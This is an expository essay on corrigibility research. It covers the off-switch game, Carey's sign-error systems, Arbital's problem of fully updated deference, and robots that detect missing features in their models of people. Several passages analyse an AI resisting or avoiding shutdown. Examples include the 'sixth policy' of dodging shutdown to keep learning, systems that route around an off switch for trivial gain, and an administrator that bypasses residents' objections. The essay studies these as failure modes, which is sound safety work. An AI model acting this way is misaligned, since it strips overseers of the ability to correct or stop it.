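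The coastal calculation is an instance of this result, with 90 per cent, +10, −30, 1 − f and 80 per cent as its five numbers. The threshold is therefore still about 27 per cent if the payoffs of +10 and −30 are averages over many possible outcomes.

This works only if people's mistakes are unrelated to how good the good plans are and how bad the bad ones are. Suppose half of the good plans are worth 2 and half are worth 18, so the average is still 10, and the residents stop all the plans worth 2 but none worth 18. They now stop half of all good plans, which is far above the threshold, but deferring to them is worth 0.9 × 0.5 × 18 − 0.6 = 7.5, which is better than acting at once. An administrator that counted how often people had resisted good plans, without also considering how much value was lost when they did, would bypass residents it ought to trust.

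### When each side sees something different

In the original game, the human knows everything relevant that the robot knows. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024) drop that assumption in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* and find that an AI may have good reason to bypass even a perfectly rational human with exactly the same goals.

In their example, a woman wants an AI assistant to delete some files. She knows whether her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and the AI doesn't. The AI knows whether the code it has obtained is legacy code, written for version 1.0, or modern code, written for version 2.0, and she doesn't. All four combinations are equally likely, and running the code has these payoffs:

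| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the AI always asks, she has only her version number to base her decision on. Her best policy is to refuse on version 1.0, where running the code loses 1 point on average, and to agree on version 2.0, where it gains 2. This averages 1 point across the four cases. If the AI instead runs legacy code without asking and consults her only about modern code, the average rises to 7/4. The AI can skip asking about legacy code because it does little harm when it fails, whereas a failure of modern code would crash her computer.

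Garber and colleagues also prove that the AI can always defer without losing anything if the human's information covers everything relevant in the AI's, and that it never needs to defer if its information covers everything in the human's. An administrator that claims to have a complete model of the residents is in effect claiming that the second case applies and their presses are redundant. If it has only read the engineering reports and guessed at why people stay, neither case applies, and a press may carry information it lacks.

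If the administrator could share all its evidence with the residents, it could then safely leave the decision to them. But sharing only part of the evidence can make an AI defer less often. In a variant of the file example, the computer runs version 1.0, 1.1 or 2.0. The AI always asks the woman if she can see only the first digit. Letting her see the full number raises the average payoff from 1 to 4/3, yet the best joint policy then has the AI ask less often. The extra detail lets them avoid the one disastrous combination and run the code in every other case, but only if the AI sometimes acts without asking her.

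Full sharing also requires people to understand what the system tells them. They can do this for a short-distance wish, such as one that depends on the state of the sea wall, but they couldn't follow a long-distance wish, so full sharing isn't an available remedy there. Garber and colleagues caution that the payoffs in such a game may leave out some of what people care about, so the policy with the highest payoff isn't always the one people would want.

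### Choices that people can't rank

Some apparent mistakes may come from how a system asks its questions. In *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) change the off-switch game so that the human first sends the robot a set of her preferences. The robot uses these to estimate her utility function, then decides whether to act, defer or do nothing. Their results agree with the original ones. If she sometimes errs, the robot will defer only if it keeps track of its uncertainty about what she wants. In 1,000 simulated games, a robot that reduced her preferences to a single best guess never deferred, while robots that kept even a rough measure of their uncertainty sometimes did.

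Benavoli and colleagues then consider someone with two aims that she can't weigh against each other. A coastal resident might care about her children's safety and also about staying with her neighbours. If a survey forces her to choose between moving and staying, she may say "stay" in January and "move" in March, because a different aim was foremost in her mind each time. Neither answer is a mistake, but a robot that assumes she has one consistent ranking will treat the change as an error and trust her less when she tries to switch it off.

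This matters for any administrator that estimates f from people's past inconsistency, because some of the changes in residents' answers from one survey to the next may reflect a real conflict between their aims. Benavoli and colleagues propose letting people answer that they can't compare the options. They prove that deferring to a rational person is then never worse than the alternatives, even when she has several competing aims.

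The proof covers her choices about the task. Benavoli and colleagues handle the shutdown command itself without relying on evidence. They would rank obeying it above any amount of success at the task, so an administrator built this way would stop when told to, whatever value it had calculated for f.

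## What if the rule for learning from people is itself wrong?

If a system's rule for learning from people is wrong, the system can update on an objection exactly as the rule requires and still carry on. The off-switch game leaves this possibility out because its robot already correctly understands what makes an action valuable to the human and how her choices reveal that value. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025), which proposes a way to give an AI goals that accept updates, points out that the game's result depends on the AI already trying to optimize a person's utility. Getting an AI to do that is a difficult open problem.

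The coastal administrator's rule for learning from people is its extrapolation procedure. Suppose a programmer accidentally reverses one scale in that procedure, so that the administrator interprets attachment to the coast as eagerness to leave. If a resident writes to say how much the harbour means to her, her letter strengthens the case for moving her. More letters like hers would make the problem worse, even if the administrator read each one carefully.

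### A plus for a minus

*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) presents small games built around this kind of error. In cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), a machine tries to maximize a person's reward while inferring from her behaviour what that reward is.

The system chooses between a safe action worth 1 to the human and a risky action worth 2 − 52θ. The number θ describes her preferences and is equally likely to be 0 or 1, but only she knows which. She recommends an action, and the system treats her recommendation as evidence about θ before deciding for itself. But in 10 per cent of systems, a sign error changes the formula to 2 + 52θ.

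| Her preferences | True value of the risky action | Value according to the faulty formula |
|---|---|---|
| θ = 0 | 2 | 2 |
| θ = 1 | −50 | 54 |

A faulty system takes the risky action whatever she recommends, because 2 and 54 are both more than 1. She loses 50 whenever θ is 1, which happens in half of the faulty systems, or 5 per cent of all cases. These cases add 0.05 × (−50) = −2.5 to the average. No outcome is worth more than 2, so the remaining 95 per cent of cases can't make up the loss. Even with the best possible recommendations, the average is about −1.05.

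Carey then adds an off switch partway along the risky path, where stopping is worth 0. The switch makes no difference, because the faulty system expects to gain 2 or 54 by continuing and so ignores an order to stop.

This system assumes that the human gives the best order more than 99 per cent of the time and otherwise chooses at random. But according to its formula, "stop" is never the best order, so it can only interpret "stop" as a random slip, which is equally likely whether θ is 0 or 1. The likelihood ratio is therefore 1, and under its own rule the system correctly learns nothing from the order. The robot in the off-switch game leaves the switch working because it assumes that people judge well. Carey's faulty system also assumes this, but it overrides people anyway.

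### Going around the button

The simplest remedy is to hard-code the system to shut down when told to, whatever it calculates. The human can then always recommend the safe action and order a shutdown if the system starts to take the risky action anyway. A working system earns 1 and a faulty one earns 0, so this policy averages 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9.

The failure returns if the system can reach the same outcome by a route that avoids the switch. A faulty system knows that people occasionally give the wrong order, so it expects to do slightly better where nobody can stop it. It therefore takes that route, and the result is again −2.5.

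Carey tries two ways to remove this incentive. The first gives the system a large reward for shutting down, but then systems without the error shut down too, and the human gets nothing from any of them. The second, utility indifference, gives the system exactly as much reward for shutting down as it would have expected from continuing. A faulty system then stays on the path with the switch if the detour would slightly reduce its reward. But if the detour brings even a trivial gain, perhaps because the system can reuse the switch's parts, it goes around. Designers could instead keep the system exactly indifferent between all its options, but then nothing determines what it does. If they tell it to break ties by deferring to the human, it will defer on everything that affects the chance of a shutdown, which defeats the purpose of giving it any autonomy.

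These numbers are invented, so the games show that such failures are possible, not that they are common. With the same payoffs, the first game would break even if the sign error affected about 6 per cent of systems instead of 10. Carey says a wrong prior would do the same damage as a sign error, and describes a system that treats two different actions as the same. It watches the human repeatedly choose the better action, predicts her perfectly, and then performs the worse one every time. An administrator could make this mistake by filing "repair the house" and "move the family" both under "make safe". It would correctly predict that residents will ask to be made safe, then move families who wanted their houses repaired.

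### The sixth policy

Carey's faulty systems don't account for the possibility that their formula is wrong. A system that was uncertain about its own goal might behave better. People want to shut an AI down when they think they know something about its proper goal that it doesn't, and an AI with this uncertainty might agree with them. Arbital's *Problem of fully updated deference* presents this hope and then an objection to it.

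Arbital's AI thinks that exactly one of three utility functions, U₁, U₂ and U₃, is correct, and gives each a probability of one third. No single outcome does well on all three. The AI also believes that people know which function is correct and would pursue it fairly well if left alone. It starts to act on U₁, sees its programmers heading for the off switch, and concludes that U₁ is wrong. It now gives U₂ and U₃ 50 per cent each, and has five policies to choose from:

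1. Continue with U₁.
2. Switch to U₂.
3. Switch to U₃.
4. Pursue whatever does best on average across U₂ and U₃.
5. Shut down and leave people to pursue their own values.

Let c be the outcome of the fourth policy, and let v₂ and v₃ be the outcomes people would bring about if U₂ or U₃ were correct. The AI prefers to shut down when

0.5 × U₂(c) + 0.5 × U₃(c) < 0.5 × U₂(v₂) + 0.5 × U₃(v₃)

For example, suppose that under U₁ the coastal residents want to move inland, under U₂ they want a higher sea wall, and under U₃ they want an open harbour and houses on stilts. The administrator would score 100 for pursuing the right goal and 0 for pursuing the wrong one, so guessing between the wall and the stilts would score 50 on average. Suppose the best compromise scores 55 either way. The residents build more slowly, but they would score 60 because they would build what they want. The administrator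 should therefore shut down, even though it is the better builder.

An uncertain AI's deference to people depends on its possible goals conflicting. Arbital gives the example of an AI unsure whether to make paperclips or staples. Filling the universe with half of each would probably score better than anything people would do, so the AI wouldn't defer to them.

The larger problem is a sixth policy, which is to avoid being shut down, learn as much as possible about which function is correct, and then optimize for it. In the coastal example, this is better than shutting down if the administrator expects to find the right goal more than 60 per cent of the time. It has good reason to expect that, because the same belief that made shutdown attractive, that the residents' behaviour reflects what they want, also implies that it can learn the right goal by studying them.

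Once the AI has learned all it can, it has no reason to defer. Arbital calls this the problem of fully updated deference. It can arise well before then, because an AI that expects its uncertainty to end has a reason to resist shutdown now. *On Corrigibility and Alignment in Multi Agent Games* (2025) reports this loss of deference in a simple model where two artificial agents learn from a human supervisor who isn't perfectly rational. As the agents become certain of what she wants, they stop being corrigible.

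Making the AI believe that it can't find out which function is correct wouldn't block the sixth policy. The AI defers to people only because it thinks their behaviour reflects the correct function, which means it can learn about that function by watching them. If it thinks their behaviour is unrelated to the correct function, it has no reason to defer. Uncertainty that no observation could resolve doesn't help either, because the AI would weight each remaining function by its probability, add them up, and pursue the total as though it had been given that goal from the start.

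### Would resisting be a mistake?

Defenders of utility uncertainty, the approach that gives an AI a range of possible human goals instead of a single fixed one, have a good reply, which is that the real trouble is a bad prior and the argument about deference adds little to it. If the right goal is on the administrator's list, and the administrator would find it and score 100, then residents who shut it down would be settling for 60, judged by their own values. The sixth policy seems sinister mainly because we suspect that the right goal is missing from the list. For example, the residents may most want to decide for themselves how to live with the sea. An administrator that gives this no probability could study them for decades and still build a wall or stilts.

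That may be right, but it gives up much of the appeal of corrigibility, which seemed to let designers correct an AI without first solving the problem of how to learn human values. If uncertainty keeps an AI correctable in the long run only when its list of goals and its learning rule are both good, designers still have to solve that problem. Uncertainty could still be useful for a while, since an AI with a lot left to learn has reason to ask questions, and researchers might improve their models of human error quickly enough to keep up with more capable AI. This is less reassuring for a system that acts on extrapolated volition, because its rule has to be right about medium- and long-distance wishes, which are the hardest to check against what living people do.

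In *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022), the blogger Scott Alexander explains the worry with an AI that wants to fill the universe with paperclips in humanity's favourite colour, the one human preference its designers succeeded in making it care about. They try to shut it down, arguing that they will then fill the universe with good things, which will at least be the right colour. The AI asks what their favourite colour is, learns that it is red, and no longer has a reason to defer to them.

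Alexander also reports an exchange between Yudkowsky and Stuart Russell, the computer scientist who founded the Center for Human-Compatible AI and co-wrote the off-switch paper. Russell objects that an AI could become certain of such an awful goal only if its designers had given every better one a probability of zero. If their prior left out people's true utility function but included one that was 0.1 per cent different, people would still get at least 99.9 per cent of the possible benefit, probably far more than they could achieve unaided. He also rejects the charge that designers who write a rule for learning values have only moved their problem up a level. He compares them to someone who can't work out the square root of a trillion-digit number in their head but makes real progress by writing a correct algorithm for it.

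Yudkowsky agrees that a learning rule is probably much simpler than a full description of human values. But he says the AI can stop deferring before it is certain. It stops looking for evidence when it no longer expects the benefits of searching to outweigh the drawbacks, and it can predict when it will reach that point. He thinks any rule people currently know how to state would by then have led the AI so far from human values that acting on its best estimate would destroy everything of value.

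Alexander doesn't take a side, but says the dispute seems to depend on whether the AI could end up with a wrong model of what people want that can't be corrected. The size of the error also matters. Russell imagines a rule that is wrong by a tenth of a per cent and leaves people worse off by about that much, while Yudkowsky expects an error that makes them lose everything. Neither offers a way to measure how wrong a particular rule would be.

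Russell also points out that "keep observing" is itself an action. He sees no problem with it if it is guaranteed to be harmless, but if it might do harm, for instance by using scarce resources or blocking the train tracks, the AI should ask permission for that too. The towns' residents might well accept an administrator that stopped the removals and went on listening, but they have reason to fear one that listens while keeping the power to restart them once it has made up its mind.

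### An AI that doubts its own formula

If Yudkowsky is right, designers would want an AI to keep doubting itself even after it has updated on the evidence. Arbital's *Hard problem of corrigibility* describes an AI that would see itself as its programmers see it, as incomplete and perhaps badly designed. The programmers would want it to check with them before doing anything drastic, even if it calculated that the action was very good.

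Ordinary uncertainty about goals doesn't produce this attitude. A sufficiently advanced AI told that its proper goal depends in some way on its programmers might by default take them apart, learn everything about them down to the molecules, update accordingly and carry on, all while following its formula faithfully. Arbital proposes that the AI should recognise that the formula connecting its goal to the programmers may be wrong, in a sense that isn't just one more uncertainty to average over.

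It is hard to say what that sense could be. Suppose the administrator sees the residents coming for the switch and updates, and its confidence in the plan drops from 90 to 89 per cent. A person might think the residents are objecting to the rule that produced the 89. But if the administrator can represent that possibility as a hypothesis, it assigns the hypothesis a probability, updates again and trusts the new figure, so any evidence that its reasoning is bad becomes another input to the same reasoning.

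Arbital compares this with Death in Damascus, a puzzle from decision theory. You can stay in Damascus or flee to Aleppo, and you will die if you choose the wrong city. Death, an excellent predictor, has told you that whichever city you end up choosing will be the wrong one. Deciding on either city therefore gives you a reason to choose the other. Taking the warning into account doesn't help you escape, because Death has already allowed for that.

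An AI with the right kind of doubt would treat an attempt to shut it down as a similar warning. It would believe that whatever it concluded about people's values would be wrong, even after allowing for their objection, and that people would do better without it. Unlike the traveller, it could escape the problem by shutting down. Some non-standard decision theories can represent the Damascus puzzle well, but according to Arbital, it isn't clear that designers could adapt the reasoning from any of them for corrigibility.

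This kind of humility may also rest on a simple principle that would be the same if aliens were building the AI. An AI might learn it by imagining that it was building another AI, and was likely to make mistakes in doing so, and asking how it would want that AI to behave. But Arbital advises against relying on such a principle alone, because testing could hardly show that an AI would still apply it the same way after becoming much more intelligent. It suggests using the principle as a backup to specific measures such as a suspend button.

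### The gardener and the flamethrower

Some people find this line of argument absurd, because an AI clever enough to be dangerous should notice when everyone is telling it to stop. Loosemore (2014), in *The Maverick Nanny with a Dopamine Drip*, makes this case against stories in which an AI told to make people happy puts them on a dopamine drip. Such an AI would know that its concepts are vague, that its probabilities can be wrong and that it has to cut its searches short. Loosemore argues that the stories make sense only if the AI treats its conclusions as beyond question despite this, which he calls the Doctrine of Logical Infallibility. If its programmers told it that the drip was plainly a design error, it would have to reply that it didn't care.

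Loosemore later gave a simpler example, a superintelligent gardener whose goal is to pick strawberries. Its planning mechanism leads it to conclude firmly that it must use a flamethrower. It knows that this will deliver smears of charcoal to the kitchen, and it hears the people there protesting. Loosemore thinks it ludicrous to suppose that such an intelligent machine would go ahead when it could switch to a safe mode.

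*Is the Doctrine of Logical Infallibility Taken Seriously?*, a forum post written in reply, says that nobody is assuming infallibility. The AI with the drip would listen to the protests, understand them, and update its beliefs about what its programmers had wanted. Those beliefs would have little effect on its actions, because its goal is to make people happy, not to do what its programmers wanted. A commenter suggests calling the doctrine goal infallibility instead, since the AI can doubt everything except its goal.

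The strawberry example can support either side, depending on what went wrong. Loosemore is right that if the gardener's goal is to deliver edible fruit, the flamethrower is a bad plan, and a machine that couldn't see this would be too incompetent to be much of a threat. But if someone defined "picked" as "no longer attached to the plant", burning the fruit to charcoal counts as a success. The gardener could then know exactly why the kitchen staff are upset, reason without error, and still use the flamethrower.

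The coastal administrator falls between these two. It can't dismiss a protest as irrelevant to its goal, because its goal is about what people want. But its extrapolation procedure alone determines how a protest counts. The same commenter observes that making people an AI's conscience won't constrain it much if the AI can exploit the way it consults them. A bad procedure could have the same effect even if the administrator isn't looking for a loophole. The administrator could sincerely tell the residents that it cares what they want and has taken their protest into account.

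Loosemore also replies that the danger depends on how designers build the machine. He distinguishes logical systems, which pursue explicit goal statements, from "swarm" systems, in which a huge number of weak constraints jointly shape behaviour and no single coding mistake determines it. In 2014 he noted that no logical system had reached human-level intelligence, while about seven billion swarm systems, human beings, had it. Modern neural networks are built more like swarm systems, so a misplaced minus sign is a less realistic worry, but a network can still learn the wrong lesson from what people say and do.

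### Which systems does this apply to?

Any system that learns about people through some rule can misread them if the rule is bad, including a neural network with no explicit goal or a simple program that never plans ahead. Collecting more evidence won't necessarily help, because the system will interpret the new evidence by the same rule.

The sixth policy requires much more of the AI, which has to compare whole futures, give each an expected value, foresee what it will later learn, and act now to protect its later self. To go around a button for a trivial gain, it must also pursue even small differences in expected value. *The Veto Variable* (Clark, 2026) sets out the assumptions behind one recent version of the argument. It argues that an agent that treats its goal as settled, and thinks it has nothing to gain from correction, will see people's power to override it as a disadvantage for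 almost any goal. But this argument covers only agents that can rank all outcomes consistently and that maximize expected value, and it doesn't show how strong their incentive to avoid being overridden is.

Some designers are trying to build agents that break these assumptions. Thornley (2025), in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, proposes training agents to have preferences only between possible futures in which they run for the same length of time before shutdown. Such an agent could prefer a good year's work to a bad one, but would have no preference between running for one year and running for two. Thornley proves that, under some further conditions, the agent would ignore how likely it was to run for any given length of time when making decisions. It would then have no reason to use resources to keep people away from the switch. This removes a motive for resistance, but it doesn't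 correct a bad extrapolation procedure, so the administrator might still begin the wrong plan.

Real systems may not closely resemble ideal maximizers. Neth notes that nothing in the transformer, the design behind today's language models, obviously corresponds to maximizing expected utility. Exact Bayesian updating is also computationally intractable in general, so even an AI built to do it could only approximate it. This weakens the argument that an AI will resist shutdown to finish learning, but it equally weakens the theorem that an uncertain AI will defer. Neth sees a general dilemma, because strong assumptions allow proofs only about systems that may never exist, and very little can be proved from assumptions weak enough to cover real ones.

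Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, avoid some of this difficulty by defining good shutdown behaviour without assuming anything about the system's internal workings. The system must shut down whenever people tell it to. It must ensure that they tell it to whenever continuing would be worse than stopping, which rules out lying to them about the plan. And stopping must never leave them worse off than a neutral baseline. Carey and Everitt prove that a system meeting all three conditions does people no harm on average.

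Only the first condition can be applied without knowing what people value. Checking the other two requires judging which outcomes are worse for the residents, and the administrator's faulty procedure would get that wrong as well. Even the first condition requires the system to understand what shutting down involves. If the administrator is shut down partway through the move, cutting its power isn't enough, because it also has to hand control back to people who can finish or reverse what it started.

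## How should the system update on resistance it did not expect?

When resistance is improbable under every hypothesis the system has, the correct explanation may be one it hasn't thought of, and comparing the hypotheses won't reveal that. Suppose the coastal administrator can think of three reasons why residents stay: habit, poverty, and love of the harbour and the graves. After months of protest, it cancels the move and announces that it will raise the sea wall instead, as the residents had asked. The next morning, the largest crowd so far arrives to switch the administrator off, which none of the three reasons would have led it to expect.

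Under all three explanations, the residents should have been pleased. If such a crowd had a 0.1 per cent chance under each, the likelihood ratio between any two is 1, so an administrator that only compares the three will learn nothing from the crowd, even though it is the strangest event the administrator has seen.

### Measuring surprise

The surprise of an observation is the negative logarithm of the probability that a model assigned to it, measured in bits when the logarithm is base 2. An event with a 50 per cent chance carries 1 bit of surprise, and one with a 0.1 per cent chance carries about 10, roughly as much as ten heads in a row from a fair coin.

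A model is suspect when the surprise is much greater than the model implied. A large number of bits doesn't by itself discredit it. Any particular sequence of 1,000 fair coin flips carries 1,000 bits, which is exactly what a correct model of the coin implies.

Statisticians look for this with a posterior predictive check. They fit a model to the data, use it to simulate many new data sets, and see whether the real data resemble the simulated ones in some chosen respect. The administrator could simulate the morning after its announcement 10,000 times and find that a crowd as large as the real one gathers in only ten runs. It could then check the crowd's average age or the number of letters it received. If those look normal, the model is wrong about turnout in particular, and checking only the letters would have missed the problem.

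The statistician George Box argued in 1980 that scientists need to criticise their models as well as estimate with them. Gelman and Shalizi (2010), in *Philosophy and the practice of Bayesian statistics*, argue that checking and revising models fall outside the Bayesian theory of how evidence confirms hypotheses. They think that treating this theory as the whole of rational inference has encouraged researchers to compare models without checking them. Gelman (2008), in *Comment*, assumes that his model is wrong and checks it to understand how it differs from the data, not to accept or reject it.

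### The catch-all hypothesis

A Bayesian could reply that the administrator should have included a catch-all hypothesis, which is the hypothesis that the truth is something the model doesn't list. Suppose it gave the catch-all 2 per cent of its belief and the three known explanations the other 98 per cent. The known explanations gave the crowd a 0.1 per cent chance, and the catch-all gave it 20 per cent. Then

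P(catch-all | crowd) = (0.02 × 0.20) / (0.02 × 0.20 + 0.98 × 0.001) = 0.004 / 0.00498 ≈ 0.80

The administrator should now think it about 80 per cent likely that the real reason is not on its list. The three known explanations share the remaining 20 per cent in the same proportions as before, so any plan that depends on one of them has lost most of its support.

This result depends heavily on the 20 per cent:

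| Chance of the crowd under the catch-all | Catch-all after the crowd |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 2% |
| 1% | 17% |
| 5% | 51% |
| 20% | 80% |
| 50% | 91% |

The numbers in the left-hand column are all hard to justify. The poverty explanation predicts, for instance, that residents will accept a large enough grant. The catch-all doesn't describe any particular world, so nobody can work out what it predicts. An administrator that chose the number after seeing the crowd could treat any oddity as a crisis or dismiss any crisis. It also couldn't give 20 per cent to each event that might surprise it, because the probabilities of mutually exclusive events can't add up to more than 1, and five such events would already reach that total.

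The administrator would do better to define a broad class of events in advance, such as "residents resist a concession they asked for", and write down how probable that class is under each hypothesis. It might base the figure for the catch-all hypothesis on earlier cases in which planners had missed something important about a town. Those cases would be a rough guide, but leaving out the catch-all hypothesis amounts to giving it a probability of zero, which no amount of resistance could raise.

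Even if the catch-all reaches 80 per cent, the administrator still doesn't know what is missing. Ordinary updating only moves probability between hypotheses already on the list, so someone has to think of a new one, perhaps that the residents object to an AI deciding for them, whatever it decides. In 2013 the economists Edi Karni and Marie-Louise Vierø proposed a rule called reverse Bayesianism, under which the old possibilities keep their odds relative to one another when someone becomes aware of a new one. If the administrator thought habit three times as likely as poverty, it should still think so after adding the new hypothesis.

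The rule doesn't determine how much probability the new hypothesis should get. It also seems wrong if the new idea undermines the evidence for the old odds. For example, the administrator may have got its three-to-one ratio from a survey and then realised that landlords could have filled in the forms.

### A test for missing reasons

Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017), in *Should Robots be Obedient?*, studied how a machine behaves when its list of human concerns is incomplete, and how it might detect this. In their model, a human repeatedly orders a robot to take one of several actions, and the robot decides each time whether to obey. An action's value to the human is a weighted sum of its features, such as safety and speed. She knows the weights, but the robot has to infer them from her orders. She is noisily rational, so she doesn't always order the best action.

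Milli and colleagues measure the robot's obedience, the probability that it does what the human ordered, and its "autonomy advantage", how much more value it produces on average than a robot that always obeys. If the robot's model is correct, it can produce more value by sometimes disobeying. When it acts on its average estimate of the weights, it never does worse in expectation than the robot that always obeys, and the two behave identically only if the human is perfectly rational. As the robot learns, it comes to obey only when her order is the best one. The more mistakes she makes, the more the robot can eventually gain, though it also learns more slowly from her orders.

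The method of inference affects how obedient the robot is early on. A maximum-likelihood robot picks the weights that make the human's orders most probable, without a prior. If the designers cap the size of the weights suitably, this robot follows its first order whenever some set of weights would make that order the best choice. A robot that uses a prior might refuse the same order. Unlike the theoretically optimal robot, the maximum-likelihood robot also acts the same way if its designers misjudge how often the human makes mistakes.

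Missing features cause more serious trouble than extra ones. In simulations with ten possible actions, robots that lacked relevant features disobeyed more than they should have, and could do worse than if they had always obeyed. Robots with irrelevant features obeyed more than they needed to, but eventually reached the full advantage over always obeying. Milli and colleagues conclude that designers should prefer too many features to too few.

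For example, suppose a low, a medium and a high sea wall score −1, 0 and +1 on safety, and the same on durability. If a robot scores the walls on only these two features, no weights make the medium wall the single best choice, because either the high or the low wall will always score at least as well. A resident who orders the medium wall may want to keep her view of the sea, but a robot with no feature for views will treat her order as a mistake and build something else.

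Milli and colleagues use orders like this to test for missing features. The robot obeys its first ten orders unconditionally. For each one, it estimates the feature weights from that order alone and checks whether they would have led it to choose the same action. If its list of features is complete, the two actions should nearly always match. If too many orders fail the check, the robot treats its list as incomplete and keeps obeying. Otherwise it starts to use its own judgement. In the simulations, this robot did better than one without the test when features were missing, and equally well when none were.

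Passing the test is weaker evidence than failing it, because a robot with hundreds of features can find weights to fit almost any single order, even one given for a reason that none of its features represent. Carey objects that the test catches only some kinds of error. In his example, a system that treats two different actions as the same would pass with a perfect score. If it never performed one of them, and that action was shutting down, it could then ignore shutdown orders permanently.

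The coastal administrator would also need a modified test. It expects some of the residents' orders to differ from what they would want on reflection, so it would have to predict their actual orders, including the mistakes. It would also need to choose carefully which orders to predict, since ten correct predictions about bus timetables would be little evidence of its accuracy about graves.

### Pushing a robot arm

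*Should Robots be Obedient?* used only simulated humans. In *Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces*, Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2018) tested a related idea with people who physically pushed a robot arm to correct it. They point out that even robots that track their uncertainty usually assume that one of their hypotheses is right. In their example, a woman pushes the arm because she wants it farther from her body. The robot has no feature for distance from people, but the push also changes the arm's distance from the table, so the robot wrongly learns that she wants it closer to the table.

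To avoid this, the robot estimates how rational the push looks. It calculates the gentlest push that would have changed the features it knows about by the same amount. If she had wanted the arm lower, she could have pushed straight down, so a hard sideways push was probably meant to correct something else. The estimate is

β̂ = k / (2 × (‖u‖² − ‖u*‖²))

where u is her push, u* is the gentlest push with the same effect on the known features, and k is the number of dimensions of a push, which is seven for an arm with seven joints. Suppose that, in some convenient unit, her push has a squared size of 10. If the gentlest equivalent has a squared size of 9.5, β̂ is 7. If it has a squared size of 3, β̂ is only 0.5. A high β̂ means she looks rational, whereas in the off-switch game a high β meant more mistakes.

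The robot then compares β̂ with values from a trial in which the researchers told people what to correct, and so knew whether the robot had a feature for it. This comparison gives the probability that one of the robot's features explains the push. The robot learns fully from the push if that probability is 1, not at all if it is 0, and partially otherwise.

In that trial, 12 people corrected an arm carrying a cup, and β̂ was significantly higher when the robot's model included the feature they were correcting. Bobu and colleagues then ran a 12-person study comparing their method with a robot that treated every push as equally reliable. When the robot's model lacked the relevant feature, their method kept its movements significantly closer to the intended ones. When the model included the feature, the two performed about equally well. Participants also reported less unintended learning with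 their method. The method only prevents the robot from learning the wrong lesson, so it makes sense that participants didn't rate it significantly better at doing the task or at understanding what they wanted.

Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020) extended the method to full demonstrations in *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*. Twelve people guided the arm as it carried a cup of coffee from a shelf to a table. When they steered around a laptop, which the robot had a feature for, it had high confidence in the right explanation for ten of the twelve demonstrations. When they kept the cup away from their bodies, which it had no feature for, it had low confidence in every explanation.

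The method failed when people started from a different position, where some of the paths that avoided their bodies also avoided the laptop. The robot confidently concluded from those paths that the people cared about the laptop. Bobu and colleagues expect this problem to be worse in more complex models, where some hypothesis can nearly always explain a single demonstration. They think the robot would then need more evidence, and more varied evidence.

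The administrator faced the same problem before its announcement. While it was trying to move people inland, residents who loved the harbour and residents who wanted to make their own decisions would have behaved much the same way. The offer of a sea wall made it possible to tell the two explanations apart.

### Erratic people or a missing reason?

A low β̂ can mean that the person pushed carelessly or that they had a good reason the robot doesn't know about. Bobu and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't distinguish a missing reason from a wrong model of how people act. They suggest that a robot sharing a task with someone could stop and ask for clarification. A robot working on its own near someone might discard a correction it can't explain and carry on.

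Discarding a correction may do little harm if the robot is carrying a cup, but an administrator that did so could compound its own errors. It would judge the residents' rationality by how well they fit its hypotheses, so residents whose reasons it had left out would seem erratic. In the off-switch game, a system has less reason to defer to people who seem erratic, so the more the administrator had left out, the less it would defer to the residents who could correct it.

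Looking for a pattern in the unexplained corrections can help. Suppose 12 people independently give the arm a push that the robot can't explain, and all 12 pushes move it away from the person. If the pushes were careless and equally likely to go either way, the chance of this would be 1 in 4,096. If a shared reason made each person 90 per cent likely to push the arm away, the chance would be 28 per cent, more than 1,000 times as high. The pattern is good evidence against carelessness, but a shared mistake could also produce it.

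A system can also misread people if it is wrong about what they could have done. In *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (2021), a robot watches someone buy peanuts but is wrong about which other packs she could have chosen. It concludes that she likes flashy packaging, higher prices and fewer peanuts. In the worst case, a person's choice is the worst for what she really wants among the options the robot thinks she had, so the robot updates strongly towards the opposite of what she wants. The administrator might do the same if it took an empty public hearing as consent because it didn't know that the buses had stopped running.

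### Asking for the missing reason

Recent work in robotics looks for ways to ask people what a correction or demonstration left unclear. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Robots That Know What to Ask*, consider a person who shows a robot how to carry coffee across a table, moving the cup past a laptop at varying distances. She may not care about the laptop, or she may have been concentrating on keeping the cup upright. The demonstrations look the same either way, so the robot can't tell from them which is true.

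Merker and colleagues tested a robot that identifies features that vary more across a person's demonstrations than they would if the person were paying attention to them. The robot then tells the person which feature it is unsure about and asks for new demonstrations with that feature in mind. In a study with 12 people, they measured the change in the robot's performance on a scale from 0 to 1. Performance rose by 0.021 on average when the robot named the feature, but fell by 0.018 when it just asked for more demonstrations and by 0.016 when it first showed people what it had learned. The differences were statistically significant but small. The researchers made sure that the robot always named the right feature, which it might not do on its own.

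*Asking Smarter Questions* (2026) uses the same kind of detection to decide which questions to ask people about their preferences. Both methods assume that a list of candidate features already includes whatever people care about. In some simulations, Merker and colleagues also had a language model remove features that a typical person would consider irrelevant. That works well for forks and apples on a table, but it could remove the features that make a particular town unusual.

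People can also teach a robot a feature that isn't on its list. In Feature Expansive Reward Learning, a person guides the arm from places where the feature is strong to places where it is weak, for instance from directly above a laptop to well away from it. A neural network then learns a measure of the feature that falls along each path. *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning* (2026) extends this by letting people move the objects while the robot's motion stays the same, so only the object they moved can explain the difference.

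The administrator could ask residents questions that change one thing at a time, such as whether they would accept the same wall, at the same height and cost, if their own council had chosen it. If the residents who came to switch the administrator off say yes, they have told it that they care who decides.

### Feedback on the learning rule

A system can learn a new reason and still have a bad rule for interpreting what people say. In *Learning Normativity*, the AI researcher Abram Demski proposes that feedback should be able to change the rule too. Designers who can't write down human values might have a system learn them, but then they must specify how it learns. If they have it learn how to learn, they must specify how it does that. A follow-up, *Four Motivations for Learning Normativity*, argues that an imperfect specification could cause serious problems at any of these levels, so the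 system should stay uncertain and keep learning at all of them. People can comment directly on only a few levels, so what the system learns at one level has to carry over to others.

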